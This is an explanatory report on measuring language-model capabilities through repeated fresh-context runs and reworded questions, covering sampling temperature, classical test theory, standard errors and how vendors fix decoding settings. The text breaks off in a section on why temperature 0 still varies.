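# Estimating Language-Model Capabilities from Repeated Answers and Reworded Questions

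## How a language model's answer is drawn

Repeated testing measures what a language model can do by asking it the same question many times, often in several wordings, with no record of earlier attempts. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. If a user gives one of them the same hard arithmetic problem twice, the two answers may differ in phrasing, method, and sometimes the final number, because the software that writes the answer makes random choices. Each answer is therefore one draw from a probability distribution over all the answers the model might have given. A tester who collects many draws can estimate properties of that distribution, especially how often the answer is right, and how reliable the estimate is.

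### Tokens, scores and temperature

A language model builds its answer from tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, describe the writing of an answer as a loop. The model takes all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate piece of software, the decoder, picks one token and appends it to the text, and the loop repeats. Under controlled conditions, the same model computes the same scores for the same text, so the randomness comes in when the decoder picks.

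The formula has one adjustable setting, the temperature T. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there were only three candidate tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the first row below.

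| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Some rows don't add to exactly 1 because of rounding. The tokens keep the same order at every temperature, but raising T brings their probabilities closer together. The first token is 7.4 times as likely as the second at T = 0.5, 2.7 times as likely at T = 1, and 1.6 times as likely at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 1, and as T becomes very large, all three probabilities approach one third.

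Sampling means drawing a token at random according to these probabilities. The decoder can do this by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, then generating a random number between 0 and 1 and selecting the token whose segment contains it. At T = 1, the first token's segment runs from 0 to about 0.67 and the second's from there to about 0.91, so a random number of 0.75 selects the second token. At T = 0.5, the first token's segment extends to 0.87, so the same number selects the first token. Some decoders also discard the least likely tokens before drawing.

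The alternative to sampling is greedy decoding, in which the decoder always takes the token with the highest score. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts the setting usually treats it as a request for greedy decoding. Greedy answers are identical every time on a well-controlled machine, but they can vary on commercial services. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a company's servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly change how the arithmetic is rounded. If two tokens are nearly tied, that may be enough to change which one scores higher.

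A tester cannot always set the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, says to remove the setting from any request in which the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* warn that setting the temperature can produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. With such models, the tester has to sample from whatever distribution the company serves.

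### How one token can change the final answer

Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 9.5 × 10^93 possible 20-token continuations. Most of the likely ones differ only in phrasing, but some differ in substance, which is why repeated testing is useful even for questions with a right answer. Each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so an early choice can affect everything after it. For example, a model working out who the British head of state is may first write down the current year, and is then likely to name Queen Elizabeth if it wrote 2021 or King Charles if it wrote 2024.

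That example comes from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, in which Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) searched for such tokens in the answers of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They started from a single answer to each question. At every position in it, they substituted each alternative token that had a probability of at least 5 percent and had the model finish the answer 30 times from that point. They used a second model to extract the final answers. They then tracked how likely each final answer was as the text grew, and used a statistical test to find sudden jumps.

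In one question, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. For the first few dozen tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin", and from there nearly every continuation ended in the wrong answer, Mia Sara. A tester would put the model's certainty at about 40 percent if judging from the first token of this answer, and at about 100 percent if judging from the last. In a physics question, the answer depended on a single digit. The model had a 54 percent chance of writing 9, which led to the wrong option, and a 29 percent chance of writing 8, which led to the right one. In a word problem about electricity use, an opening parenthesis changed the most likely result.

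How common this is depends on the task. Bigelow and colleagues found at least one abrupt shift in 27 percent of answers to grade-school math problems, 43 percent of answers to multiple-choice exam questions, 63 percent of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, and none of the answers to a simple coin-flip puzzle. They tested only one model on 30 questions per task, because the method uses about a million tokens for each answer examined, so the percentages are rough and a poor guide to current systems. The same mechanism could still affect any model that writes one token at a time and reads back its own text. The more recent *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) gives some evidence on where the forks occur. It branches a model's reasoning at selected points, and on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, 83 percent of those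 points fell inside or directly after a key step, for instance halfway through an equation.

A single answer, however confident it sounds, is only one of the answers the model could have given. To find out how often the model answers correctly, a tester has to ask the question many times, starting over each time.

### What a fresh context removes

A language model can easily start again on a question because answering does not change the numbers that make up the model, which training has fixed. Anything else the model can use is in its context, the text in front of it, which consists of instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the part of the answer it has already written. If a user repeats a question within one chat, the first answer is in the context and will influence the second. If the user asks again in a new request, the context does not include the first answer.

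By default, the large providers handle each request separately. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that a developer who wants a conversation must send the full history with every request. Both companies also offer optional features that store the conversation on their servers, and a tester has to leave these off.

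A fresh context removes the earlier attempts, any feedback on them, and anything the model might have picked up from other questions in the same test. It does not remove what the model learned in training. If the training text included the question and its solution, all of the runs benefit equally, so repetition won't reveal it. A fresh context also doesn't prevent changes in other material added to the question. Hydari and Iqbal point out that when a system adds search results or stored notes that differ between attempts, the model call "is not actually repeated under the same conditions".

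People can't be tested this way because they remember the question. Test theory defines a person's "true score" as an average over independent repetitions of the same test, but those repetitions are largely imaginary.

### Seven correct answers out of ten

An item is one test question and its scoring rule, such as "award 1 point if the final number is 21, otherwise 0". A run is one complete answer that a model produces in a fresh context, and its score is the number of points it earns under that rule. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items. Benchmarks vary greatly in size, which affects how people run them. According to *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), in the fall of 2025 the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index ran the 30 items of the 2025 AIME ten times each, and the more than 12,000 items of the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro once each.

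The item success rate is the probability that a model answers a given item correctly under stated settings. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) bases its account of benchmarking on this rate, giving each item its own probability of a correct answer and treating each run as a draw with that probability. Nobody can observe the rate directly, so a model that gets an item right in 7 of 10 runs may have a true rate above or below 70%.

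The mean score is 7/10 = 0.7, which estimates the item success rate. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely the scores scatter. Seven runs scored 1, which is 0.3 from the mean, and three scored 0, which is 0.7 from it, so the variance is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. When every score is 0 or 1, the variance can be calculated more quickly as the mean times one minus the mean, which here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

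The standard error measures roughly how much the share of correct answers would vary from one set of ten runs to another. It is the square root of the single-run variance divided by the number of runs, here √(0.21 / 10) ≈ 0.145. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean, here from about 0.42 to 0.98. If the tester repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 percent of the intervals computed this way should contain the true rate.

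Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives these formulas for averages over many items. They also apply to many runs of one item, as long as the runs are independent. However, they assume a large number of runs, and ten is too few. If all ten runs had been correct, the formula would give a standard error of zero and an interval of no width, as though the model could never fail. The interval from 0.42 to 0.98 is therefore only rough, but it shows that ten runs leave the true rate very uncertain. A model whose true rate on the item is one half will still get seven or more right out of ten about 17 percent of the time. With 70 correct out of 100, the interval narrows to between 0.61 and 0.79, and with 700 out of 1,000, to between 0.67 and 0.73. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

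### Repeating a question and rewording it

All of those runs used exactly the same text. They provide an estimate of how often the model succeeds when given that text under those settings, and adding runs can make the estimate as precise as the tester needs. They don't show whether the success rate would be the same if someone had phrased the question differently.

To see whether wording affects a model's accuracy on an item, the tester needs runs over several wordings. The tester can write paraphrases, which are rewordings meant to keep the item's meaning, correct answer and difficulty, or vary the instruction template, which is the wording placed around every item, such as a request to give the answer as a single letter. Suppose the item above, with an accuracy of 0.7, has four paraphrases, and the model gets them right in 9, 8, 3 and 8 of ten runs. The average over all five wordings is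 still 0.7, but the score of 3 is hard to attribute to chance, because a model with a true rate of 0.7 would get 3 or fewer right in only about one in a hundred sets of ten runs. More runs of the original wording would not have revealed this low score.

Repeating a question with its answer options in the same order can't show whether the answer depends on that order. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) reports an extreme case. Park and colleagues gave survey questions from psychology to a version of GPT-3.5, with about 1,000 runs per study, each a new request at a temperature of 1. The model gave almost the same answer to some questions every time. When asked for its political orientation, it identified as conservative in 99.6 percent of runs, and the standard error on that figure is only about 0.2 percentage points. When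 Park and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the model identified as liberal in 99.3 percent of runs.

The size of this swing is not a reliable estimate of how much rewording affects the accuracy of today's systems, because the model was old, the question had no correct answer, and reversing a list of options is not quite a paraphrase. But the result does show that a very small standard error can apply to only one presentation of a question. Whether that matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A company that will send the same fixed instructions a million times has good reason to measure only that text. Someone who wants to claim that a model can solve a certain kind of problem, however a user phrases it, needs to test other wordings too.

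## Why people are usually tested with one response per question

Examiners normally ask each student each question only once, because a student who is asked again remembers the first time. Psychologists still wanted to know how far they could trust a single score, so they developed a theory based on repetitions that nobody could carry out.

### Observed scores and true scores

A student who gets 31 questions right on a 40-question test might have got 29 on a worse day, or 34 with a few lucky guesses. Classical test theory, which dates from the early 20th century, describes a score as a sum:

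X = T + e

Here X is the observed score, T is the true score and e is the error. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), a review of the statistics of testing, gives the usual definition of the true score. It is the average number of correct answers the person would get over infinitely many independent sittings of the same test, assuming they remember nothing between sittings.

The errors average out to zero because each is defined as a deviation from the person's average. This definition also makes the name "true score" a little misleading, because T is what the person would average on this particular test, which may differ from what the person knows. For example, a student who misreads the same minus sign in every repetition loses that point every time, so the loss lowers the true score instead of counting as error.

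Nobody can split a single score into its two parts, because 31 could be 30 plus 1 or 34 minus 3. With some further assumptions, though, psychologists can estimate how large the errors tend to be across a group. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variance of the observed scores equals the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. The reliability of a test is the share that comes from the true scores:

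reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = 1 − Var(e) / Var(X)

Suppose the true scores in one school have a variance of 36 and the errors have a variance of 9. The observed scores then have a variance of 45, the reliability is 36/45 = 0.8, and a typical error is √9 = 3 questions. In another school the students are more alike, and their true scores have a variance of only 9. The same test has a reliability of 9/18 = 0.5 there, although each student's score is as precise as before. Reliability therefore depends on the group as well as the test, and it is no help for a single test-taker, because one true score has no variance.

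### What repetition does to a person

*Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and Van Heerden, 2002) explains that test theory borrowed its idea of error from astronomy. An astronomer who measures a star's position twenty times gets slightly different numbers and can average them, because measuring the star doesn't change it. But people who are tested repeatedly learn, get tired and become familiar with the procedure, so their later answers depend on their earlier ones.

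People can remember their earlier answers, which reduces how much new information each repeated answer provides. Ten independent runs of a model with a success rate of 0.7 on an item give a standard error of about 0.145. If a student with the same chance of success recalls the first answer and writes it down nine more times, the ten answers contain no more information than one, so the standard error is √0.21 ≈ 0.46.

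Learning is worse, because it changes the rate that the tester is trying to estimate. A student might fail three times, see the trick and then succeed seven times. Their chance of success was close to 0 before they saw the trick and close to 1 afterward, but it was never 70 percent, even though they scored 7 out of 10. Fatigue and boredom lower the rate, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out the effect of learning.

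Psychologists use the term "retest effect" for the change in scores that comes from having taken a test before. It is usually a gain, and it can occur even if the second test has new questions, because the person has got used to the format and the timing.

### Mr. Brown and the United Nations

In 1959 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld imagined a way around this problem. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick adopted it in *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968), the standard work on classical test theory. An interviewer asks Mr. Brown whether he is in favor of the United Nations, then washes his brain and asks him again. Mr. Brown is unsure what he thinks, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes says no. After many rounds, the proportion of yes answers estimates the probability that he says yes, which is his true score on the question.

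Borsboom and colleagues point out that most famous thought experiments support or refute a theory, as when Galileo imagined tying a light object to a heavy one to show that Aristotle was wrong about falling bodies. Lord and Novick needed the story of Mr. Brown for a different purpose, to give their central term a meaning. On the most widely used interpretation of probability, a coin's chance of landing heads is the share of heads in an endless series of unrelated tosses. Mr. Brown's chance of saying yes would likewise be the share of yeses in an endless series of unrelated answers, which no real person can give. In the story, the brainwashing makes his answers resemble throws of a die, so the mathematics of dice applies to them. Borsboom and colleagues call this a "functional" thought experiment, and they think it is the most common kind in science. A confidence interval in medicine or economics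 also depends on what would have happened in a long series of repetitions that nobody ran.

The story doesn't specify what changes between one answer and the next, or by how much. If the washing returns Mr. Brown to exactly the same state, with the same headache and the same noise outside, it is hard to see why he would ever change his answer. If his mood and surroundings can vary, his true score depends on how much they vary.

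### How testers manage without repetition

The most common substitute for repeating a question is to ask many different questions once each. Lucky and unlucky answers partly cancel in the total, so the total is more stable than any one answer. The same happens with language models. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports the answers of 50 models to psychological questionnaires in which some questions appeared twice. For three questions with identical prompts, the two answers matched in 70.5 percent of cases and had a correlation of 0.55. For another 35 questions that appeared in two questionnaires, the correlation between each model's average in one and its average in the other was 0.915. But a tester who has a stable total still knows little about a person's chance of success on any single question.

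To estimate reliability, a tester can write parallel forms, which are two tests with different questions, matched so closely that each person has the same true score on both and the errors have the same variance. Suppose a person scores X = T + e on one form and X′ = T + e′ on the other, and the errors are independent. The two scores share only T, so their covariance across people is Var(T). Dividing this by the product of the two standard deviations, which is Var(X) because the forms have equal variances, gives a correlation of Var(T) / Var(X), which is the reliability. In the first school above, scores on two parallel forms would have a correlation of 0.8. Such forms are difficult to write, because a tester can check that they have the same average and variance in a group, but not that each person's true score is the same on both.

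Another option is to give the same test again after a delay. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to give people a personality questionnaire twice, for instance two weeks apart, and correlate the two sets of scores. People remember their answers if the gap is too short, and they may have changed if it is too long. The correlation can also hide a retest effect. If three students score 10, 14 and 18 the first time and 15, 19 and 23 the second, the correlation is 1, even though every student gained five points.

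Many testers can't arrange a second sitting at all, so they estimate reliability from one. They treat each question as a very short parallel form and look at how strongly the questions correlate with one another across people. With k questions and an average correlation of r between pairs of them, a widely used formula gives

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For 20 questions with an average correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 4 / 4.8 ≈ 0.83. For 40 such questions, it gives 8 / 8.8 ≈ 0.91. The formula doesn't account for why the questions correlate. If they share a flaw, such as a layout that confuses the same people each time, it counts the effect of the flaw as reliability.

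Psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, is the main exception to testing people with one response per question. A researcher may play a listener pairs of tones several hundred times, asking each time which tone was louder, and then plot the share of correct answers against the difference in loudness. Remembering the last answer doesn't help, because the louder tone comes first or second at random. Most of the learning happens in practice rounds, and breaks limit fatigue. Each point on the plot is one person's success rate at one level of difficulty, much like a model's item success rate. The method doesn't work for an algebra problem, because a person who has solved it once will usually know the answer the next time.

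### One person's chance, or a share of people

Item response theory models, which testers use widely, predict the chance of a correct answer from a person's ability and the properties of the question. Since testers rarely get more than one answer per person to the same question, it isn't obvious what they mean by a probability of 0.7. *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models* (Holland, 1990) discusses two interpretations.

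On the "stochastic subject" interpretation, 0.7 means that one person, such as Mr. Brown, would answer correctly in 70 percent of repetitions if repetitions were possible. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch took a similar view in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, where each encounter between a person and a question has its own probability of a correct answer. On the "random sampling" interpretation, 0.7 is the share of people at a given level of ability who get the question right. Each person's answer may be entirely predictable. For example, a question about the capital of Mongolia may divide equally able people into those who have learned the answer and those who haven't.

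If 100 equally able people answer once each and about 70 are right, either interpretation could be correct. A second answer from each person, with their memory of the first erased, would show which one is. The table gives the results to expect under each interpretation.

| | Right both times | Right once | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every person has a 0.7 chance | 49 | 42 | 9 |
| 70 people always succeed, 30 always fail | 70 | 0 | 30 |

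People can't give a second independent answer to the same question, so human testing data usually don't show which interpretation is right. Chen and colleagues, summarizing Holland's paper, say that both interpretations have strengths but that random sampling may be the firmer basis for statistics. Random sampling doesn't require imagining that Mr. Brown could answer the same question repeatedly and independently.

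The psychologist Peter Molenaar made a broader argument about the gap between groups and individuals, using the idea of ergodicity from thermodynamics (MATILDA, *Ergodicity in psychology*). In an ergodic process, studying many individuals at one moment gives the same statistical results as studying one individual over a long time. A process is ergodic only if everyone follows the same statistical pattern and that pattern stays the same over time. People differ from one another, which breaks the first requirement, and they learn and age, which breaks the second. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell conclude that findings about differences between people rarely apply to an individual.

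A relationship that holds between people can be reversed within each person. Students who finish an exam quickly may score higher than slow ones, because able students need less time, yet each student may do worse when hurrying. A teacher who only compared students with each other might wrongly advise everyone to speed up. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, used six studies with repeated measurements to compare variation within and between people, and they consider most social and psychological processes unlikely to be ergodic. But Borsboom and Haslbeck, in *Integrating Intra and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, propose connecting the two by writing psychological theories as formal models, from which a researcher can work out what to expect both within one person and between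 people.

For a language model, this means that 100 runs are a poor substitute for 100 people. A model that solves a problem in 70 of 100 runs has the same percentage as a class in which 70 of 100 students solve it. But all of the model's variation comes from a single test-taker, while much of the class's variation may come from differences in what the students know. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of models, reports that some studies treat a model as a single test-taker and check whether its answers stay stable. Others give the model a range of profiles or reworded questions and treat the results as coming from a population.

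### What a fresh context makes real

A language model can actually be given Mr. Brown's treatment by starting each run in a fresh context, and it doesn't tire between the first run and the thousandth. The story leaves unexplained what varies between Mr. Brown's answers, but the tester knows that a model's answers vary mainly because of the decoder's random draws.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) treats independent runs with the same prompt and settings as the direct counterpart of retesting a person. The errors come from sampling, rounding and unannounced updates to the model, rather than from mood or fatigue, as they would in a person. Lin suggests giving the whole test 5 to 100 times in separate sessions, depending on how much the answers vary, or continuing until the confidence interval is narrow enough. The sessions don't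 need to be two weeks apart, as they might be for a person. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* also has the same model complete the questionnaire many times under the same conditions.

Even so, some researchers test models just as they would test people. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves, tested 41 models on 180 questionnaire items under three conditions. Each model answered each item once per condition, and each of the 22,140 requests had its own context. The researchers estimated reliability from the correlations between items, using the formula for α above. They sampled at a temperature of 1, and they argue that this makes such statistics meaningful. With greedy decoding, repeated answers would nearly always match, leaving almost no random error to measure.

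*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that most AI tests rely on classical test theory without acknowledging it. These tests treat each answer as a noisy but unbiased measurement and take the average as the model's capability. Testers usually have to accept one answer per question from a person, but they can collect more from a model, where the main obstacle is the cost of computing.

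Even with a fresh context for each response, a model's true score depends on sampling settings such as temperature. In the earlier example of three candidate tokens, if the most likely token is the correct answer, the model's true score is 0.67 at a temperature of 1 but 0.87 at 0.5. Both are valid true scores, and classical test theory gives no reason to prefer one. Lin lists stability across such settings, and across versions of a model, as a separate kind of reliability "without parallel in classical psychometrics".

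Dependence on wording is a more familiar problem, since a person's true score is also specific to one test. Lin treats reworded prompts as parallel forms. With a model, the tester can check whether two wordings are parallel by running each enough times to see whether the model has the same success rate on both. This check is impossible with a person. In the earlier example of five wordings, the one with only 3 correct answers out of 10 was probably not parallel to the rest.

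The model may also change or disappear. By July 2026, nine of the 50 models from the original study behind *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* were no longer available, so the researchers could not test them again. Lin considers unannounced updates the greatest threat to reproducing a result. If a company replaces a model without changing its name, the runs before and after the change come from different models. A tester who pools those runs could get a success rate of 70 percent that describes neither version, because one succeeds 50 percent of the time and the other 90 percent.

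## Choosing the temperature and keeping the answers independent

A model's true score can differ at every temperature, so a tester has to choose a temperature before the first run. Many have chosen 0 (greedy decoding). One run per question then seems to be enough, and another laboratory with the same model should get the same result. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) recommended 0 for problem-solving tasks because it made results easier to reproduce and, in their tests, did not lower accuracy.

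### What temperature 0 hides

A run at temperature 0 shows which token the model ranked first, but not how likely that token was. Suppose a model answers true/false questions with a single token. At temperature 0, it scores 1 whether the right answer has a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, and it scores 0 if that probability is 0.49. Repeating the run can't distinguish 0.51 from 0.99, because every run gives the same answer.

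In longer answers, the greedy path may not lead to the model's most common answer. Say a model can start a problem in three ways. One has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a wrong answer, while the other two, at 0.35 and 0.25, both lead to the right one. At a temperature of 1 the model is right 60 percent of the time, and at 0 it is always wrong. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that greedy decoding can commit a long chain of reasoning to early tokens that don't represent the model's wider range of answers.

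Miller calculates how temperature 0 affects a whole test of single-token true/false items. The calculation uses between-item variance, which is variation among the success rates of different items, and within-item variance, which is variation among runs on the same item. At a temperature of 1, the success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in Miller's first example and from 1/3 to 1 in the second. At temperature 0, every rate above one half becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0.

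| | Mean score | Between-item variance | Average within-item variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates from 0 to 1, at T = 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| The same items at T = 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Rates from 1/3 to 1, at T = 1 | 2/3 | 1/27 | 5/27 |
| The same items at T = 0 | 3/4 | 3/16 | 0 |

In the first example, the within-item variance disappears at temperature 0, but the between-item variance triples and the total stays at 1/4. With 100 items and one run each, the standard error of the mean score is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05 at either temperature. At a temperature of 1, the tester can reduce it to about 0.032 by running each item ten times, which divides the within-item variance by ten. At temperature 0, extra runs change nothing. (These standard errors assume that the items are a sample from a larger pool of similar questions.)

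In the second example, the mean itself rises from 2/3 to 3/4 with no change in the model, because three quarters of the rates are above one half. A tester who used this score to estimate the model's accuracy at a temperature of 1 would overstate it by 8 percentage points, and more runs or items would not correct the error.

Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. The tester should measure at the temperature they want to know about, such as 0 for a product that runs at 0. They should reduce noise by running each item more times or, if the answer is a single token, by reading that token's probability directly.

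### Accuracy between 0 and 1

Miller's examples are hypothetical, and in most tests of real models the average score has hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 1. Renze and Guven gave 100 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, ten times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. None showed a statistically significant change in accuracy.

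More recent models behave similarly. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of how well models recall little-known facts, compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for four open-weight models (ones anyone can download), including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. *GYROval* (2026) found no significant difference between temperature 0 and the developers' recommended settings in eleven models, although its questions concern cultural values and have no right answers.

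Some claims of a best temperature have very little evidence behind them. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on math problems peaks at moderate temperatures. Accuracy was 31.4 percent at temperature 0, 32.1 percent at 0.4 and 0.7, and 29.5 percent at 1. Each figure comes from 156 answers, so the gain over temperature 0 is a single correct answer, 50 instead of 49. The standard error of each percentage is nearly 4 points, so chance could also explain the drop at 1.

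Greedy decoding can reduce accuracy when a model starts repeating itself, because it makes no random choices that might break the loop. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to about 2 bits per stored number. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased its accuracy from 60.6 to 65.0 percent and cut the share of answers with loops from 28.8 to 18.0 percent. A smaller model under the same compression got 16 to 17 percent right at both temperatures, and nearly all of its answers looped or ran out of space.

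The average can also stay stable while accuracy on individual items changes a lot. On two of Renze and Guven's ten problem sets, GPT-3.5's accuracy on individual problems differed significantly between temperature 0 and the higher settings. At temperature 0 it got each problem either always right or always wrong, while at the higher settings its results on individual problems were mixed. The average over all the problems stayed about the same, much as in Miller's first example.

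Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured these changes much more finely. They ran four fairly small open-weight models on coding, math and reasoning questions, typically 1,500 times per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every question, the success rate followed one of two curves. In the first, the model always succeeds at temperature 0 and does worse as the temperature rises. In the second, it always fails at 0, does best at some higher temperature, and then gets worse. On some questions of the second type, a very small amount of randomness gives the model a fairly high success rate, so a test at temperature 0 records complete failure on questions the model can often solve.

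Losses on some questions and gains on others can cancel out, which would explain why the averages vary so little with temperature. They also mean that no temperature is best for every question. Orly and colleagues define a question's efficient range as the temperatures at which its success rate is at least half of its peak. This range narrows slowly as questions get harder. Any temperature between 0 and 1 will often do for estimating an average over many questions, but studying individual questions requires a much more careful choice.

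### Too little randomness and too much

If the temperature is very low, repeated runs are nearly identical. For example, suppose the right token has a probability of 0.95 at a temperature of 1 and a single wrong token has the other 0.05. At a temperature of 0.3, the model would produce the wrong token about once in 18,000 runs, so a hundred runs would almost certainly show no failures. At a temperature of 2, it would produce the wrong token 19 percent of the time. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), which estimates a model's uncertainty from repeated completions, uses 0.7 for its main results. It reports that lower settings understate the uncertainty and higher ones add noise unrelated to it.

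The noise matters most in long answers. At any given point, a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense, and a higher temperature increases their combined probability. Suppose each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking a token that ruins the answer. About 1 percent of 1,000-token answers will then fail. If a higher temperature raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, about 63 percent will fail. The model would rarely make these errors in ordinary use, so they are weak evidence of what it can do.

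La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, observed this kind of collapse in some models but not others. La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models on 50 grade-school math problems and 50 questions from MMLU-Pro at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. When the temperature was raised from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six included Qwen3.5-9B, released in 2026.

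At 1.3, the six models more often ran on until they reached the limit of 1,024 tokens or stopped without stating an answer. The share of such outputs rose by 26 to 78 points, but the models did not give more wrong answers. In a sample of cut-off answers from Llama-3.1-8B, all those generated at 1.3 were incoherent, while all those generated at 0.7 were sensible but too long for the limit. On the math problems, which need answers about half as long, only two models lost more than 12 points. Training also affects the size of the loss. Hermes-3-8B, which another developer trained from the same base model as Llama-3.1-8B, lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro, half as many as Llama-3.1-8B.

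Decoders can discard very unlikely tokens before the draw. The most common method, top-p, keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the earlier example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the first two, which add up to 0.91. The decoder then rescales their probabilities to about 0.73 and 0.27. A related method, min-p, sets its cutoff relative to the top token. With a min-p of 0.2, for example, the decoder discards any token less than one fifth as likely as the top one.

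La Rosa found that such methods help mainly where accuracy has already collapsed. At temperature 1.3, every method improved the fragile models, and the best one for each model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. On the models that stayed accurate, no method clearly improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, but with only 50 questions per task, a gain of up to 9 points is still possible.

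### Settings that developers recommend or fix

The usual default temperatures fall in the range where the models in these studies mostly kept performing well. La Rosa lists a default of 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 for a popular program that runs models on personal computers, and 1.0 for the services of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral suggests a much lower temperature, 0.15, for some of its models. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results, especially in difficult math and reasoning. Testing such a model at temperature 0 could therefore lower its score.

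The same temperature can affect two models very differently, as La Rosa's results at 1.3 show, so using one temperature for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Messing treats temperature as a "dose" the tester chooses, unlike items and wordings, which represent a larger set the tester could have used. On this view, a tester who tries several temperatures should report a success rate for each, since a rate pooled over 0.2 and 1.0 may not match the rate at either temperature.

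Testers cannot choose the temperature for many recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku 5.5, which appeared earlier in this report. Google says that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore temperature, top-p and similar settings, and that later generations will return an error if a request includes them. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives the same rule for that model. Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports these settings either, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many developers' models.

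A service that ignores the temperature setting is worse than one that returns an error, because a tester could request temperature 0, get answers generated at the company's own setting, and publish them as greedy results. A tester can check for this by sending an open-ended prompt 20 times at temperature 0. If the answers already differ in the first few words, the service has probably ignored the setting.

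Some models restrict when the temperature can be set. *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes company guidance that GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature only when its reasoning effort is set to "none". Testing that model at temperature 0 therefore means testing it without the reasoning that many users rely on.

One advantage of fixed settings is that the company serves the same distribution to everyone, so testers measure the model under the conditions its users get. Miller recommends testing this way in any case.

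### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

Even where a tester can set the temperature to 0, rounding can change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied, because the rounded result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. A computer that kept only three significant digits would round 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice would give 1,000. Adding the two 4s together first, and then adding 1,000, would give 1,008, which the computer would round to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token.

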